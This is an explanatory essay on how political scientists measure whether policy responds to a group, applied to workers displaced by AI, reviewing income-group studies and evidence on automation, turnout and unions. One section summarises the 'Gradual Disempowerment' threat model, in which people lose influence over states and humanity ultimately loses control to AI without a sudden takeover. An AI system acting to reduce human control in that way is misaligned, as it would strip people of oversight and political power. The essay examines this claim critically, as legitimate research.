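# How to detect whether policy is ceasing to respond to people displaced by AI

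## What it means for policy to respond to a group

Policy responsiveness is the degree to which a government becomes more likely to adopt a policy as support for it rises, either among the whole public or within one group. Political scientists have measured it since the early 1960s by comparing survey responses with what legislatures then do. Much of the work this century has compared responsiveness to rich, middle-income and poor citizens. The same methods can be used, with some difficulty, to compare responsiveness to displaced workers, who have lost a job or a line of work to AI or other automation, with responsiveness to everyone else.

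Suppose a legislature passes a law that pays to retrain laid-off office workers, and a poll the year before found that 70 percent of those workers favoured it. Legislators may have acted because the workers wanted the law, but they may also have acted because employers short of electricians lobbied for it, or because the rest of the public, a much larger group, liked the idea too. The workers may even have come to favour retraining because ministers spent a year recommending it. A researcher couldn't tell these explanations apart from this one law, or from a hundred such laws if the workers had favoured every one. To start telling them apart, a researcher needs a long list of proposals, some popular with the workers and some not, and a record of which ones became law.

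### The basic equation

With such a list in hand, the researcher can fit a line through it. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes the standard form as follows, crediting the political scientist Christopher Achen (1978) among others:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

*Policy* is 1 if a proposal became law within a set period and 0 if it did not. *Preferences* is the share of the group in favour. The intercept, α, is the predicted chance of adoption for a proposal that nobody in the group supports. The responsiveness slope, β, is how much that chance rises as support goes from nobody to everybody. The error term holds everything else that affected whether a particular proposal became law, such as a recession, a court ruling or a committee chair's opposition.

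Some invented numbers may help. Let α be 0.10 and β be 0.40. A proposal that 20 percent of the office workers favour then has a predicted chance of 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 18 percent. At 50 percent support the chance is 30 percent, and at 80 percent support it is 42 percent. Now set β to zero and α to 0.30. Every proposal has a 30 percent chance, loved or hated. The workers still get three in ten of the things they want, but they also get three in ten of the things they detest, and their opinion makes no difference to either figure. (Many researchers bend the line into an S-shaped curve, a method called logistic regression, so that no prediction falls below 0 or rises above 1. The units of β change; the idea does not.)

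Researchers were comparing public opinion with legislators' behaviour before the equation existed. Miller and Stokes (1963), in *Constituency Influence in Congress*, used interviews with members of the US House, their opponents and samples of their constituents in 116 districts, all conducted just after the 1958 election. They ranked members by their votes and districts by average opinion in three areas of policy, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. At 1, every district relatively keen on welfare spending has a relatively keen member, while at 0, a district's opinion doesn't help predict its member's position. The correlation was nearly 0.6 for civil rights, about 0.3 for social welfare, and −0.09, or effectively zero, for foreign involvement.

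The field moved from correlations to slopes partly because a correlation can be very strong even when the legislature as a whole sits well to the right or left of the public, as Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013) point out in *Representation*. Achen's regression at least splits the relationship into parts with separate meanings. Slopes are also better for tracking a trend, because a correlation depends on how widely opinion varies as well as on how legislators behave. If districts grew more alike in their views, the correlation would shrink even if every legislator kept reacting to opinion exactly as before, but the slope would not change.

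Miller and Stokes compared districts, whereas the worked example above compares proposals, a method that became popular after the political scientist Martin Gilens used it to study American income groups.

### Getting what you want, and getting it because you want it

Congruence is how closely policy matches what a group wants, whatever the cause of the match. People often treat it as the same thing as responsiveness, but a government can respond to a change in what people want and make policy less congruent by doing so. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives the example of a state with an $11 minimum wage whose citizens used to want $10 and now want $11. Raising the wage to $12 would respond dollar for dollar to that change but move policy away from what citizens want, while leaving it at $11 would be entirely unresponsive but match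 what they want exactly.

This also happens in real legislatures. Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes that legislators in ten US states cast on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, and compared each vote with the referendum result in the legislator's own district. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Matsusaka also estimated a slope for each chamber on each law, and the slopes explained less than 1 percent of the variation in congruence. The steepest slope was for the North Dakota Senate in 2015, on a bill to allow corporate dairy and pig farms. Senators from districts that were more supportive of the bill were much more likely to vote for it, but only 36 percent of the votes matched the district's majority, and voters rejected the law.

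The North Dakota pattern also holds in the pooled data, which are less noisy than slopes from a single bill in a single chamber. Congruence was about 80 percent on laws that voters kept and 49 percent on laws they repealed, while the slope was, if anything, steeper for the repealed laws. Matsusaka concludes that nobody should use responsiveness as a stand-in for congruence, but says it may be the right measure for studies of how policy adjusts. A study of whether governments have stopped adjusting to a group is one of these.

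Influence is a stronger notion than either. Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, defines it as the causal impact of citizens' preferences on policymakers' choices. The slope equals influence only if nothing else that affects policy is correlated with the group's opinions, which is a demanding condition. A military threat can raise both public support for defence spending and the spending itself, even if policymakers ignore the polls. Citizens of countries with large welfare states tend to approve of them, but the policy may well have produced the approval.

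Politicians' own views also affect how they vote. Miller and Stokes noted that a representative who comes from a place will probably share its dominant values, even if voters never considered the matter. In their survey, fewer than one in five people in contested districts had read or heard anything about both candidates. Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators' own ideology explained most of their votes, with constituent opinion second and far behind. The evidence was much more consistent with theories in which voters elect like-minded people than with theories in which legislators follow opinion for fear of losing the next election.

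Voters may be quite content with representation that rests on a shared outlook. It looks less secure for a group whose circumstances are changing fast, since the agreement can lapse when outlooks diverge. The same goes for coincidental representation, where a group gets what it wants because a more influential group wants the same thing.

Bartels strongly criticizes studies that look at one group's slope, β, by itself, arguing that a positive association between a group's support for policies and their adoption establishes neither congruence nor influence. That seems right about the level of β. A change in β is a bit more useful, because something must have caused it (a change in politicians, in other groups' opinions, or in the surveys) and researchers can look for that cause.

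Legislators also respond to people in ways other than making policy. Eulau and Karps (1977), in *The Puzzle of Representation*, separated four kinds of responsiveness: policy, service to individual constituents, the allocation of public money and projects, and symbolic gestures. Service includes following up on a late unemployment payment. Researchers can measure it by sending officials messages from constituents and counting the replies, and Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites*, pooled the results of such experiments. One of them, *Gender Differences in Legislator Responsiveness*, covered 6,000 US state legislators and found that women were more likely to answer than men. These experiments give cleaner evidence than anything available for policy, because the researcher controls who writes and what the message says. But a legislator can answer every letter from a laid-off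 clerk and still vote against everything the clerk wants, so a high reply rate is not evidence that policy is responding to displaced people.

### Income percentiles and correlated opinions

Most research on unequal responsiveness concerns income, and it describes people by income percentile. A tenth of a country's families have incomes below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and nine tenths below the 90th. "Support at the 90th percentile" means the estimated share of people at about that income who favour a policy.

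Enns puts the 90th percentile of family income in 2022 at just over $155,000, and gives the example of a family with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Surveys rarely reach enough millionaires to support conclusions about them, so findings about "the affluent" in this literature are usually about people like these teachers.

Correlation can also measure how far two groups like and dislike the same proposals. Across the 1,779 proposals in Gilens's data, support at the 90th income percentile correlates at 0.94 with support at the 50th and at 0.84 with support at the 10th. Proposals that are relatively popular with the well-off are nearly always relatively popular with people in the middle.

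Two groups can disagree about policies even when their preferences are correlated. Suppose 25, 45 and 65 percent of one group favour three proposals, and 40, 60 and 80 percent of another group favour the same three. The correlation is 1, but support is 15 points higher in the second group for each proposal, so it has a majority for two of them while the first group has a majority for only one. If the government enacts those two, most of the second group gets what it wanted both times, and most of the first group only once.

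### What would count as ceasing to respond

Nobody has a good answer to how large β should be, and a higher number is not always better. In a passage that Bartels quotes, Gilens does not claim that perfect responsiveness would be best, since majorities can be shortsighted and minorities have rights. Preferences can also be ill-informed. Displaced workers might demand retraining in a trade that is about to be automated too. Some survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Americans view "assistance to the poor" much more favourably than "welfare".

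Policy shapes opinion as well as following it, which complicates estimates of influence. Scudder and Grillos argue that some of this shaping is healthy, since people are supposed to change their minds after hearing an argument. They would also test whether officials gave a group's case a fair hearing before deciding against it, which β cannot capture. They find no ideal level of responsiveness in democratic theory, so they recommend comparing responsiveness across countries, issues and groups, and over time.

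Here, "ceasing to respond" means that β falls over time for one group. Two other situations can look similar. β may have been low for the group all along, in which case automation did not reduce it, or β may have fallen for everybody, as it would in a political deadlock. If a legislature started passing half as many laws of every kind, the chances in the earlier example would drop from 18, 30 and 42 percent to 9, 15 and 21 percent, and β would drop from 0.40 to 0.20 for every group.

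| Situation (invented slopes) | β for displaced workers, before and after | β for everyone else, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0.40, then 0.40 |
| Ceasing to respond to one group | 0.30, then 0.05 | 0.40, then 0.40 |
| Falling for everybody | 0.30, then 0.05 | 0.40, then 0.15 |

The later figure for displaced workers is 0.05 in every row. A researcher who began measuring only after the workers lost their jobs would see the same low slope in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher would also need a measurement from before the job losses and a comparison group.

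Slopes have changed in this way before. Bartels and colleagues estimated one for each Congress from 1875 to 2010 by relating House members' voting records to their districts' presidential vote. In the South the slope was low and sank gradually through the early twentieth century, while outside the South it fluctuated. The southern slope rose substantially once the region's politics began to change in the 1950s, and since the 1970s the two regions have mostly moved in parallel. As Bartels and colleagues acknowledge, using votes to stand for opinions measures responsiveness only to voters, and for much of that period many Black southerners could not vote. Such a measure would also miss displaced workers who stopped voting, so surveys are the safer source.

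For roughly the last part of that record, Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro had argued the opposite, that presidents and Congress had become less responsive to the average American since the 1970s. Bartels and colleagues explain much of the conflict by noting that the two claims concern different slopes. One relates each member to a district, the other relates national policy to national opinion, and the second can fall while the first rises. The national slope is probably the one to watch for displaced workers. Laid-off office workers are scattered across hundreds of districts and are a majority in few or none, so a House whose members all follow their districts could still pass nothing the workers want.

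## Why governments might stop responding to people whose work is replaced

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known explanation for why β might fall for displaced workers. It argues that people could lose influence over governments, economies and culture through many small steps, without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, a modern state needs its citizens to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army and the police. That need gives it a reason to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints, in addition to any reason elections provide. AI that can do the same work reduces the need, so the state has less reason to serve people, even if nobody in government decides to neglect them and elections continue as before.

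The full argument ends with humanity permanently losing control, which is a far larger claim than a fall in β for displaced workers.

### Do states serve people because they need them?

The history behind the argument is plausible but unsettled. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy came from competition between states, because those that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) also treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* lists among these conditions factories that brought workers together in cities where they could strike, and governments that came to rely on mass taxation and mass armies. It concedes that scholars have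 not agreed on a single theory of what caused democracy.

One weak point in the essay's argument is that politicians, rather than states, make decisions. The essay's emphasis on strikes helps with this. A legislator loses almost nothing when one more clerk stops paying income tax, but will certainly notice a strike that closes the ports. If software can do the strikers' jobs, the strike puts much less pressure on the legislator.

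Pensioners are a counterexample, because politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions even though they no longer work and cannot strike. One reason is that they vote. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022) uses survey data from 23 European countries and estimates that older people are about 24 percentage points more likely to vote than otherwise similar younger people. Unemployed people are about 8 percentage points less likely to vote than people in work, and a clerk laid off at 40 probably resembles the unemployed more than the retired. Pensioners also benefit because nearly everyone expects to become one and there are still plenty of workers to pay for them. A very large displaced population might have neither advantage.

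*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what AI agents do, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but think they could survive in form only. *How to Count AIs* seems right about formal power, but that leaves open whether displaced people would use their votes and whether anyone would organise them.

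### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, live mostly on oil revenue and so need their citizens' work less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), argues that governments raising most of their revenue from AI capital would likewise lose their incentive to look after people. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of their oil money on citizens.

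A government that hands out subsidies and public-sector jobs regardless of what people say they want is still unresponsive, with a high α and a β near zero. Norway fits the argument less well. It was a democracy before it found oil and it still is one, so perhaps resource money does the most harm where governments were not very accountable to begin with. In accountability, most countries now adopting AI at scale look more like Norway than like Saudi Arabia.

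The comparison also assumes that the state gets the money, which it may not. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI systems are not taxable persons, so governments may lose the income and payroll taxes that displaced workers paid. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone. When an AI agent takes over the job, the same value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less, and it may end up in another country. The paper models a country like the United Kingdom that imports its AI. Such a state would be short of money, which is a different problem from not needing its citizens. It would probably reject expensive proposals from every group, so β would fall for all of them.

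Nobody can test the general argument directly yet, because no state has automated most of its work. Researchers have data, mostly from industrial robots, on some narrower ways automation might reduce a group's influence.

### Exposed workers vote less

González-Rostani scored the occupations of people in the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2018 by how easily computers could do them. Workers in the most automatable occupations were 5.6 percentage points less likely to vote than workers in the least automatable, and 1.7 points less likely to have joined a demonstration. In the 2012 survey, they were also 7.4 points less likely to feel close to any party. The turnout gap was slightly smaller among richer people and where unions were stronger. Between the least and most automatable occupations, turnout fell from 83 to 77 percent in the poorest fifth and by about 5 points, from 88 percent,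 in the richest. The gap was about 4 points where unions were strongest and 6 where they were weakest.

These figures compare different people, so they don't show that anyone stopped voting after a machine took over their tasks. People who end up in routine jobs may have been less interested in politics to begin with. The journal version, *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (2024), reports effects in the same direction.

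*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It examines changes in turnout in American counties from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. It estimates each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area had in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later installed. Because a local event, such as the collapse of a union, might affect both robot adoption and turnout, the study predicts American adoption from adoption in five European countries, which such events are unlikely to have influenced. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) cut turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point.

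Competition from Chinese imports cost areas about as much income as robots did, but it did not reduce turnout. In a survey experiment, respondents thought that layoffs caused by automation were more inevitable than layoffs caused by imports, and that the federal government was less able to do anything about them. If these beliefs explain why robots reduced turnout, AI could have a larger effect, since people constantly hear that it is unstoppable.

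Suppose, as a crude approximation, that a group's influence is proportional to the votes it casts. A drop in turnout from 83 to 77 percent would then lower β from 0.30 to about 0.28, much less than the fall to 0.05 in the earlier invented example. Lower turnout would matter more if parties gave up on the group altogether, and there are hints of that. Chugunova and colleagues found that areas exposed to robots got fewer and cheaper campaign advertisements, and that these were more likely to blame unemployment on trade and less likely to mention social security.

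Other workers may get angry instead of withdrawing. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark, India, the UK and the US, and found that "transactional" workers, roughly those who work for the pay, were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system. In the UK they were also more in favour of dismantling existing institutions than people who value work for its own sake, but this was a baseline difference and not a reaction to AI. Angry workers can gain influence if parties compete for them, but that influence might be on the wrong proposals. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which exposure to robots raised support for radical-right parties, which tend to be sceptical of redistribution or vague about it. β for exposed workers could therefore rise on immigration and fall on retraining.

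### Unions and candidates

Unions get workers to the polls, donate to candidates and lobby for laws. They also help people who never joined. Becher and Stegmueller (2020), cited by Agnolin and colleagues, found that strong unions make legislators more responsive to poorer constituents. Robots weaken unions, possibly by shrinking the industries where unions are strong, or by making strikes less damaging to employers, which leaves unions with less to offer their members.

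Agnolin and colleagues found evidence that robots reduce union membership by shifting jobs to less unionised industries. Few European countries publish union membership by region, so they estimated it for 15 countries from survey answers and census counts, for 2002 to 2018. An increase in robot exposure of one standard deviation reduced the share of workers in unions by just under 0.2 percentage points, about half of the average yearly decline. They report this as 34 percent of a standard deviation, but that standard deviation is only about half a percentage point, which is what remains after removing lasting differences between regions and year-to-year changes in each country. Robots had no clear effect on membership within an industry.

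Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, also studied how legislators voted. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, scores members of Congress on how often they vote its way, and Balcázar related changes in the scores of 412 House districts, over roughly 2004 to 2014, to robot exposure. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the probability of a vote with the unions by 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points according to the text, and by two according to the abstract. The estimates range from 0.7 to 1.8 depending on what the regression controls for, and the smallest could be due to chance. Robots had no detectable effect on the Democratic vote share, so the decline in votes with the unions was probably not simply the result of Republicans winning Democratic seats.

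This is the closest to direct evidence that automation changes how legislators vote, but the scorecard measures agreement with the AFL-CIO's positions, not β for displaced workers. Many laid-off workers are no longer in a union and may care about different bills, so a legislator's score can drop without the legislator becoming less responsive to them.

The union findings may also not apply well to AI. Robots replaced workers in some of the most unionised industries. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that in the US in 2025, unions represented 4.4 percent of workers in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance, compared with 11.2 percent of all workers. Programmers and bank staff have very little union influence to lose, so for unions they more likely belong in the "always low" row of the earlier table. Teachers and librarians, at about 36 percent,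 are the exception.

Automation may also change who runs for office. A chapter on the US in the thesis *Essays on the Material Origins of Political Change* (Agnolin, 2025) found fewer candidates from automatable occupations in areas with more robots. Since legislators' own outlook explains much of how they vote, having fewer such candidates could matter more than a change of one or two percentage points in turnout.

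### Lobbying by those who gain

The companies that profit from automation will have more money to spend on politics, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use it. The evidence on this is the thinnest of all. Balcázar found that labour contributions fell relative to corporate ones where robots spread, although the fall in labour contributions alone was not statistically significant. He had to leave out lobbying because the records do not link it to districts. Lauren McFerran, who leads the AFL-CIO's technology institute, told Axios that Congress had taken only "baby steps" on AI at work and blamed massive lobbying budgets. She may be right, but she represents one side of the dispute, and Congress makes only small changes on many subjects.

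Lobbying would be easiest to see in proposals about AI itself. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, reviews surveys showing that people want more than compensation for lost jobs. They also have views on how fast AI should arrive and how governments should regulate it. It is still unclear whether parties take up those views.

### The expected trace in β

The mechanisms should lower β for different people and at different speeds. The timings below are rough guesses based on how the mechanisms work, since no study has measured them.

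| Mechanism | Whose β should fall | How soon | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state needs its citizens less | Everyone who lives on wages or benefits, including people who still vote | Over decades, as revenue moves from wages to AI | Political deadlock; a budget squeeze |
| Exposed workers vote less | Exposed workers, especially poor ones, but not those who keep voting | One or two elections after turnout drops | Any other cause of low turnout in the same group |
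| Unions weaken | Low- and middle-income workers generally, mainly on labour and welfare law | Five to ten years or more | Anti-union laws; factories moving abroad |
| Winners lobby | Exposed and displaced workers, on AI regulation, AI taxes and job protection | Within one Congress | Other voters turning against those proposals |

A fall in β only among displaced workers would therefore be weak evidence for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because the turnout, union and lobbying mechanisms also predict it. All three could operate in a state that still badly needs most of its citizens. Steelworkers had lost jobs, unions and political attention long before anyone worried about AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument differs in predicting that β falls even among people who vote and belong to unions, and falls furthest in countries whose revenue has shifted most from wages to AI. Testing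 that would require data from many countries over a long period.

A steady β wouldn't refute the argument, because coincidental representation could keep it steady as long as most people still work.

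## How responsiveness to income groups has been measured

Most estimates of β for separate groups of citizens are for income groups. The best-known study that compares proposals is by Gilens. The best-known one that compares places, as Miller and Stokes did with districts, is Bartels's study of US senators.

### From survey questions to slopes

*Affluence & Influence* (Gilens, 2012) examines how closely federal policy followed the preferences of Americans at different income levels. Because nobody has a list of every policy a government might adopt, Gilens took proposals from old opinion polls. According to *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), Gilens and a team of assistants found 1,923 questions in national surveys that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, with no conditions attached. They then removed constitutional amendments,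 matters for the Supreme Court, questions without income data and proposals with an unclear outcome, which left 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002.

The polls recorded income in brackets that varied from poll to poll. For each question, Gilens therefore fitted a curve relating income to support and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. Each estimate draws on the whole sample's answers, not just those of respondents at that income.

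The assistants next searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change had happened within four years of the poll. Most of the changes that did happen came within two years. Gilens could then run a separate regression for each income group, using the group's level of support for each change and a 1 or a 0 for the outcome.

Enns gives a slope of 0.31 for the 10th income percentile and 0.49 for the 90th. These slopes come from a logistic regression, so they are not on the same scale as the invented slope of 0.40 used earlier. They describe odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When support at the 10th percentile rises from 20 to 80 percent, the odds of adoption go up by a factor of about 2.4, compared with about 3.9 for the same rise at the 90th. If a proposal with 20 percent support had a one-in-five chance of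 becoming law, its chance at 80 percent support would be about 37 percent using the slope for the 10th percentile and 49 percent using the slope for the 90th.

In the full data, policy is related to what poorer Americans want, though less closely than to what better-off Americans want. Because the groups agree so often, these relationships can't establish which group influenced policy. Gilens therefore looked only at proposals on which two groups differed by more than ten points. Among these, the slope relating policy to poorer Americans' preferences fell to about zero. This result made the work famous, but Enns disputes it.

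The list includes a proposal only if a pollster thought the whole country should be asked about it, which favours subjects in the news. It could easily omit a scheme that matters mainly to laid-off clerks. But it does include many ideas that Congress never took up, so a popular proposal that Congress ignored is counted as not adopted. Gilens and Page calculate that when a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, it happened about 30 percent of the time, and even when 80 percent wanted it, only about 43 percent of the time.

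### Senators and their constituents

*Economic Inequality and Political Representation* (Bartels 2005) used a telephone survey of 9,253 people, conducted just after the elections of 1988, 1990 and 1992. The survey interviewed at least 150 people in every state, whereas ordinary national polls reach very few people in small states. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Bartels sorted them by family income into three groups of very roughly equal size, with incomes below $20,000, between $20,000 and $40,000, and above $40,000.

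To measure what senators did, he used a standard score that summarises all of a senator's votes in a two-year Congress, from −1 for the most liberal member to +1 for the most conservative. The regression was:

Senator's score = α + β<sub>low</sub> × Low + β<sub>middle</sub> × Middle + β<sub>high</sub> × High + γ × Party + error

*Low*, *Middle* and *High* are the average opinions of the three income groups in the senator's state, each multiplied by the group's share of the state's respondents. If senators gave every constituent the same weight, the three slopes would be equal. Over the three Congresses from 1989 to 1994, Bartels estimated β<sub>high</sub> at 4.15 and β<sub>middle</sub> at 2.66, so a high-income constituent counted for about 1.5 times as much as a middle-income one. β<sub>low</sub> was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

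Constituents' opinions had a modest effect compared with party. Shifting middle-income opinion from that of Massachusetts, the most liberal state in the survey, to that of Arkansas, the most conservative, raised the predicted score by 0.34. The same shift among high-income constituents raised it by 0.39. The predicted scores of a Republican and a Democrat with identical constituents differed by a little under 1.

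Low-income opinion also had no detectable effect on four votes about abortion or on a 1989 vote to raise the minimum wage, which mattered most to low-income people. Republican senators responded about twice as strongly as Democrats to high-income constituents, but neither party's senators responded measurably to the bottom third.

Bartels then tested whether better-off constituents counted for more because they voted more, knew more about politics or contacted their senators more often. Contact helped a little, while turnout and knowledge did not. Together the three explained 24 percent of the gap between high- and low-income constituents in senators' overall scores, and 3 percent of it on abortion. This is some evidence against the idea that governments will stop responding to exposed workers because they vote less. But it is only one test, and it compared people at a single time rather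 than following a group whose turnout was falling.

Later work on Congress has had mixed results. Hayes's *Responsiveness in an Era of Inequality* examined the Senate in the 2000s and found that senators consistently responded to upper-income constituents. But Enns reports that Bhatti and Erikson repeated Bartels's analysis with two much larger surveys and found no difference between income groups. Bartels could not rule out that members of the House responded to all three income groups equally.

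Small samples probably explain some of this. Bartels had about 185 respondents per state, and on average fewer than 60 of them were in the low-income group. If 3 percent of adults were displaced workers, the same survey would include five or six of them in each state, far too few to measure their opinions. Comparing proposals is more promising for displaced workers because a national sample can pool them from every state.

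### One group at a time, or several at once

Gilens estimated his slopes of 0.31 and 0.49 in separate regressions, one for each income group, while Bartels put all three groups into the same regression. Much of the disagreement about inequality in responsiveness comes from this difference.

Gilens and Page's study shows how much it can matter. They kept the 1,779 proposals and added a measure of organised interests. They took the lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had listed as the most powerful in Washington, and added the ten industries that reported spending the most on lobbying. For each proposal, coders recorded which of these were for it and which against it, and Gilens combined the counts like this:

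Alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same for opponents. The score uses logarithms (ln) because an eleventh ally presumably matters less than a second. Five strong opponents and no supporters give a score of −1.79, and a sixth strong opponent lowers it only to −1.95.

Gilens and Page used support at the 50th income percentile to represent the preferences of average citizens and support at the 90th to represent those of "economic elites". They scaled each predictor to run from 0 to 1, so their slopes are not comparable with the earlier ones.

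| Predictor of adoption | Slope in a model of its own | Slope with all three in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Support at the 50th income percentile | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support at the 90th income percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest-group alignment | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page predicted whether a proposal would be adopted from the preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups. With the other two held at neutral, a proposal that one in five affluent people favoured had an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had a 45 percent chance. The chance stayed at about 30 percent whatever average citizens thought. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary people have little or no independent influence and mostly get what they want when more influential groups happen to want the same thing. The three predictors together account for only about 7 percent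 of the variation in outcomes.

They also separated business groups from mass-membership groups. Business groups had nearly twice the effect, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on a typical proposal. Individual business and membership groups seemed about equally influential. The positions of membership groups as a whole bore little relation to what average citizens wanted, but labour unions tended to take the same side as the public. Weaker unions could therefore also reduce exposed workers' representation in this measure.

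The average citizen's slope fell from 0.64 to 0.03, and drops like this are common in this literature. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed English-language studies from 2004 to 2020. Of the 1,561 titles they found, 25 were studies that reported a slope for at least two income groups, and they collected 1,163 estimates from these. The estimates are on different scales, so they compared groups within each model and classified the result. They called bias towards the rich "extreme" if the slope was positive for the rich and negative for the poorer group, meaning that policy seemed to follow the rich and move against the poorer group.

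Policy responded more to the rich than to the poor in about two thirds of 308 comparisons, and more to the poor in 12 percent. Responsiveness was roughly equal in 5 percent, and the remainder were too ambiguous to classify. Extreme bias was the most common result, at 32 percent. Policy responded more to the rich than to the middle class in about 60 percent of comparisons, usually by less than a factor of two. A small excess of estimates fell just past the usual threshold of statistical significance, a sign that some studies with weaker results went unpublished.

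The frequency of extreme bias is puzzling because policy would have to follow one group and go against the other, even though rich and poor mostly like the same proposals. Elkjær and Klitgaard found that 96 percent of the models producing this result included several income groups at once. After adjusting for other differences between studies, the predicted probability of extreme bias between rich and poor was 0.59 in these models and 0.08 in models that examined each group separately. Between rich and middle, the probabilities were 0.15 and 0.09. These are probabilities that a study will find extreme bias, not that a government will show it.

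Gilens and Page would say that only the joint model measures influence, and that the separate models merely pick up agreement. Alternatively, the joint model may be unable to separate the effects of opinions this similar, and survey error, which is likely to be larger for the poor, may shift estimated influence towards the rich. Elkjær and Klitgaard looked for evidence by comparing regions. They reasoned that if joint models measured influence, the choice of model should matter less in Europe, where lower-income people are supposed to have more political power. It mattered just as much. This counts somewhat against the joint models, but the argument assumes that poorer Europeans do have more power, which is one of the things the studies were trying to find out.

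More than a third of the 25 studies used only joint models. Elkjær and Klitgaard recommend estimating each group separately first, then adding joint models where feasible. Anyone tracking displaced workers should also use the same model over time, because switching from separate to joint models could make β for displaced workers appear to fall sharply even if nothing in politics had changed.

### Outside the United States

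Gilens and Bartels both tended to attribute their results to money in politics. The United States has expensive, privately funded campaigns, weak unions and low turnout, so one would expect European governments to respond more equally. Researchers have tested this by applying Gilens's method in Germany (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer), the Netherlands (Schakel), Norway (Mathisen) and Sweden (Persson). All of them found that policy responded more to the affluent.

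The lists are shorter than Gilens's, from 266 proposals in Germany to 844 in Sweden. In models with one income group at a time, support at the 90th percentile clearly predicted adoption in all four countries. In Germany and Sweden, support at the 10th and 50th percentiles did not. In Norway, support at every income level predicted adoption, but the slope was steeper for richer people, much as in the United States. With the four countries pooled, the slope for the 10th percentile was about a quarter as steep as for the 90th, and the slope for the 50th was about half as steep.

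Comparing one country's slopes with another's is risky because the polls differ. Within two years of the poll, 57 percent of the German proposals had been adopted, compared with 13 percent of the Swedish ones. This gap is probably due at least partly to how the proposals were chosen. The German list comes from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about whatever the government is already discussing, while the Swedish list comes from academic surveys.

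The pooled European data also allow a comparison over time, which is rare in this field. On economic and welfare policy, right-leaning governments favoured the affluent before 1998 and left-leaning governments did not, but from 1998 onwards left-leaning governments favoured them too. This looks like governments ceasing to respond to a group, and it could be explained without AI, because many social democratic parties moved towards the centre in the 1990s. However, the German data only begin in 1998, so part of the change could come from adding Germany to the pool.

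Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, studied about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries from 1978 to 2017, using answers from some two million people. Their main measure is congruence rather than β. A group's congruence on a proposal is the share of the group that favoured it if it was adopted within five years, and the share that opposed it if it wasn't. Congruence averaged 53.7 percent for the poorest fifth, 55.1 percent for the middle three fifths and 57.1 percent for the richest fifth. The gap is small but appears nearly everywhere, and the rich did better than the poor in 92 percent of the years. Persson and Sundell also counted how often the majority of each group got its way, which was 51 percent of the time for the middle, 48 percent for the rich and 40 percent for the poor.

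Some of the gap in congruence between rich and poor may have nothing to do with whom governments listen to. Poorer people were more likely to favour change in general (51.3 versus 48.0 percent on average), and where most proposals fail, people who want more change are disappointed more often. If one proposal in four went through, for example, that difference alone would account for about half of the gap. Displaced workers will probably want a lot of change, such as new benefits, training and rules on AI, so their congruence could be low even if β for them were the same as for everyone else. This is a good reason not to rely on congruence to track them.

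Persson and Sundell also found no significant link between a wider gap and higher income inequality, looser campaign finance rules, lower turnout or weaker unions. Elkjær and Klitgaard's review is consistent with this, as it gives no sign that gaps are larger in the United States. The predicted share of comparisons with extreme bias towards the rich over the poor was about seven in ten outside the United States and three in ten inside it, probably partly because joint models were more common outside. For comparisons of the rich with the middle class, the US and non-US results were almost identical.

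The review also did not find significantly wider gaps on economic policy, or on specific measures that get little public attention, where money should have the most influence. Party mattered somewhat. In American studies, the rich did better than the poor in about eight out of ten cases under Republicans and about two out of three under Democrats.

These results count against the mechanisms in the previous section, particularly weaker unions and lower turnout, but do not rule them out. Persson and Sundell had turnout data only for whole countries, so they could not test whether a group loses influence when its own members stop voting.

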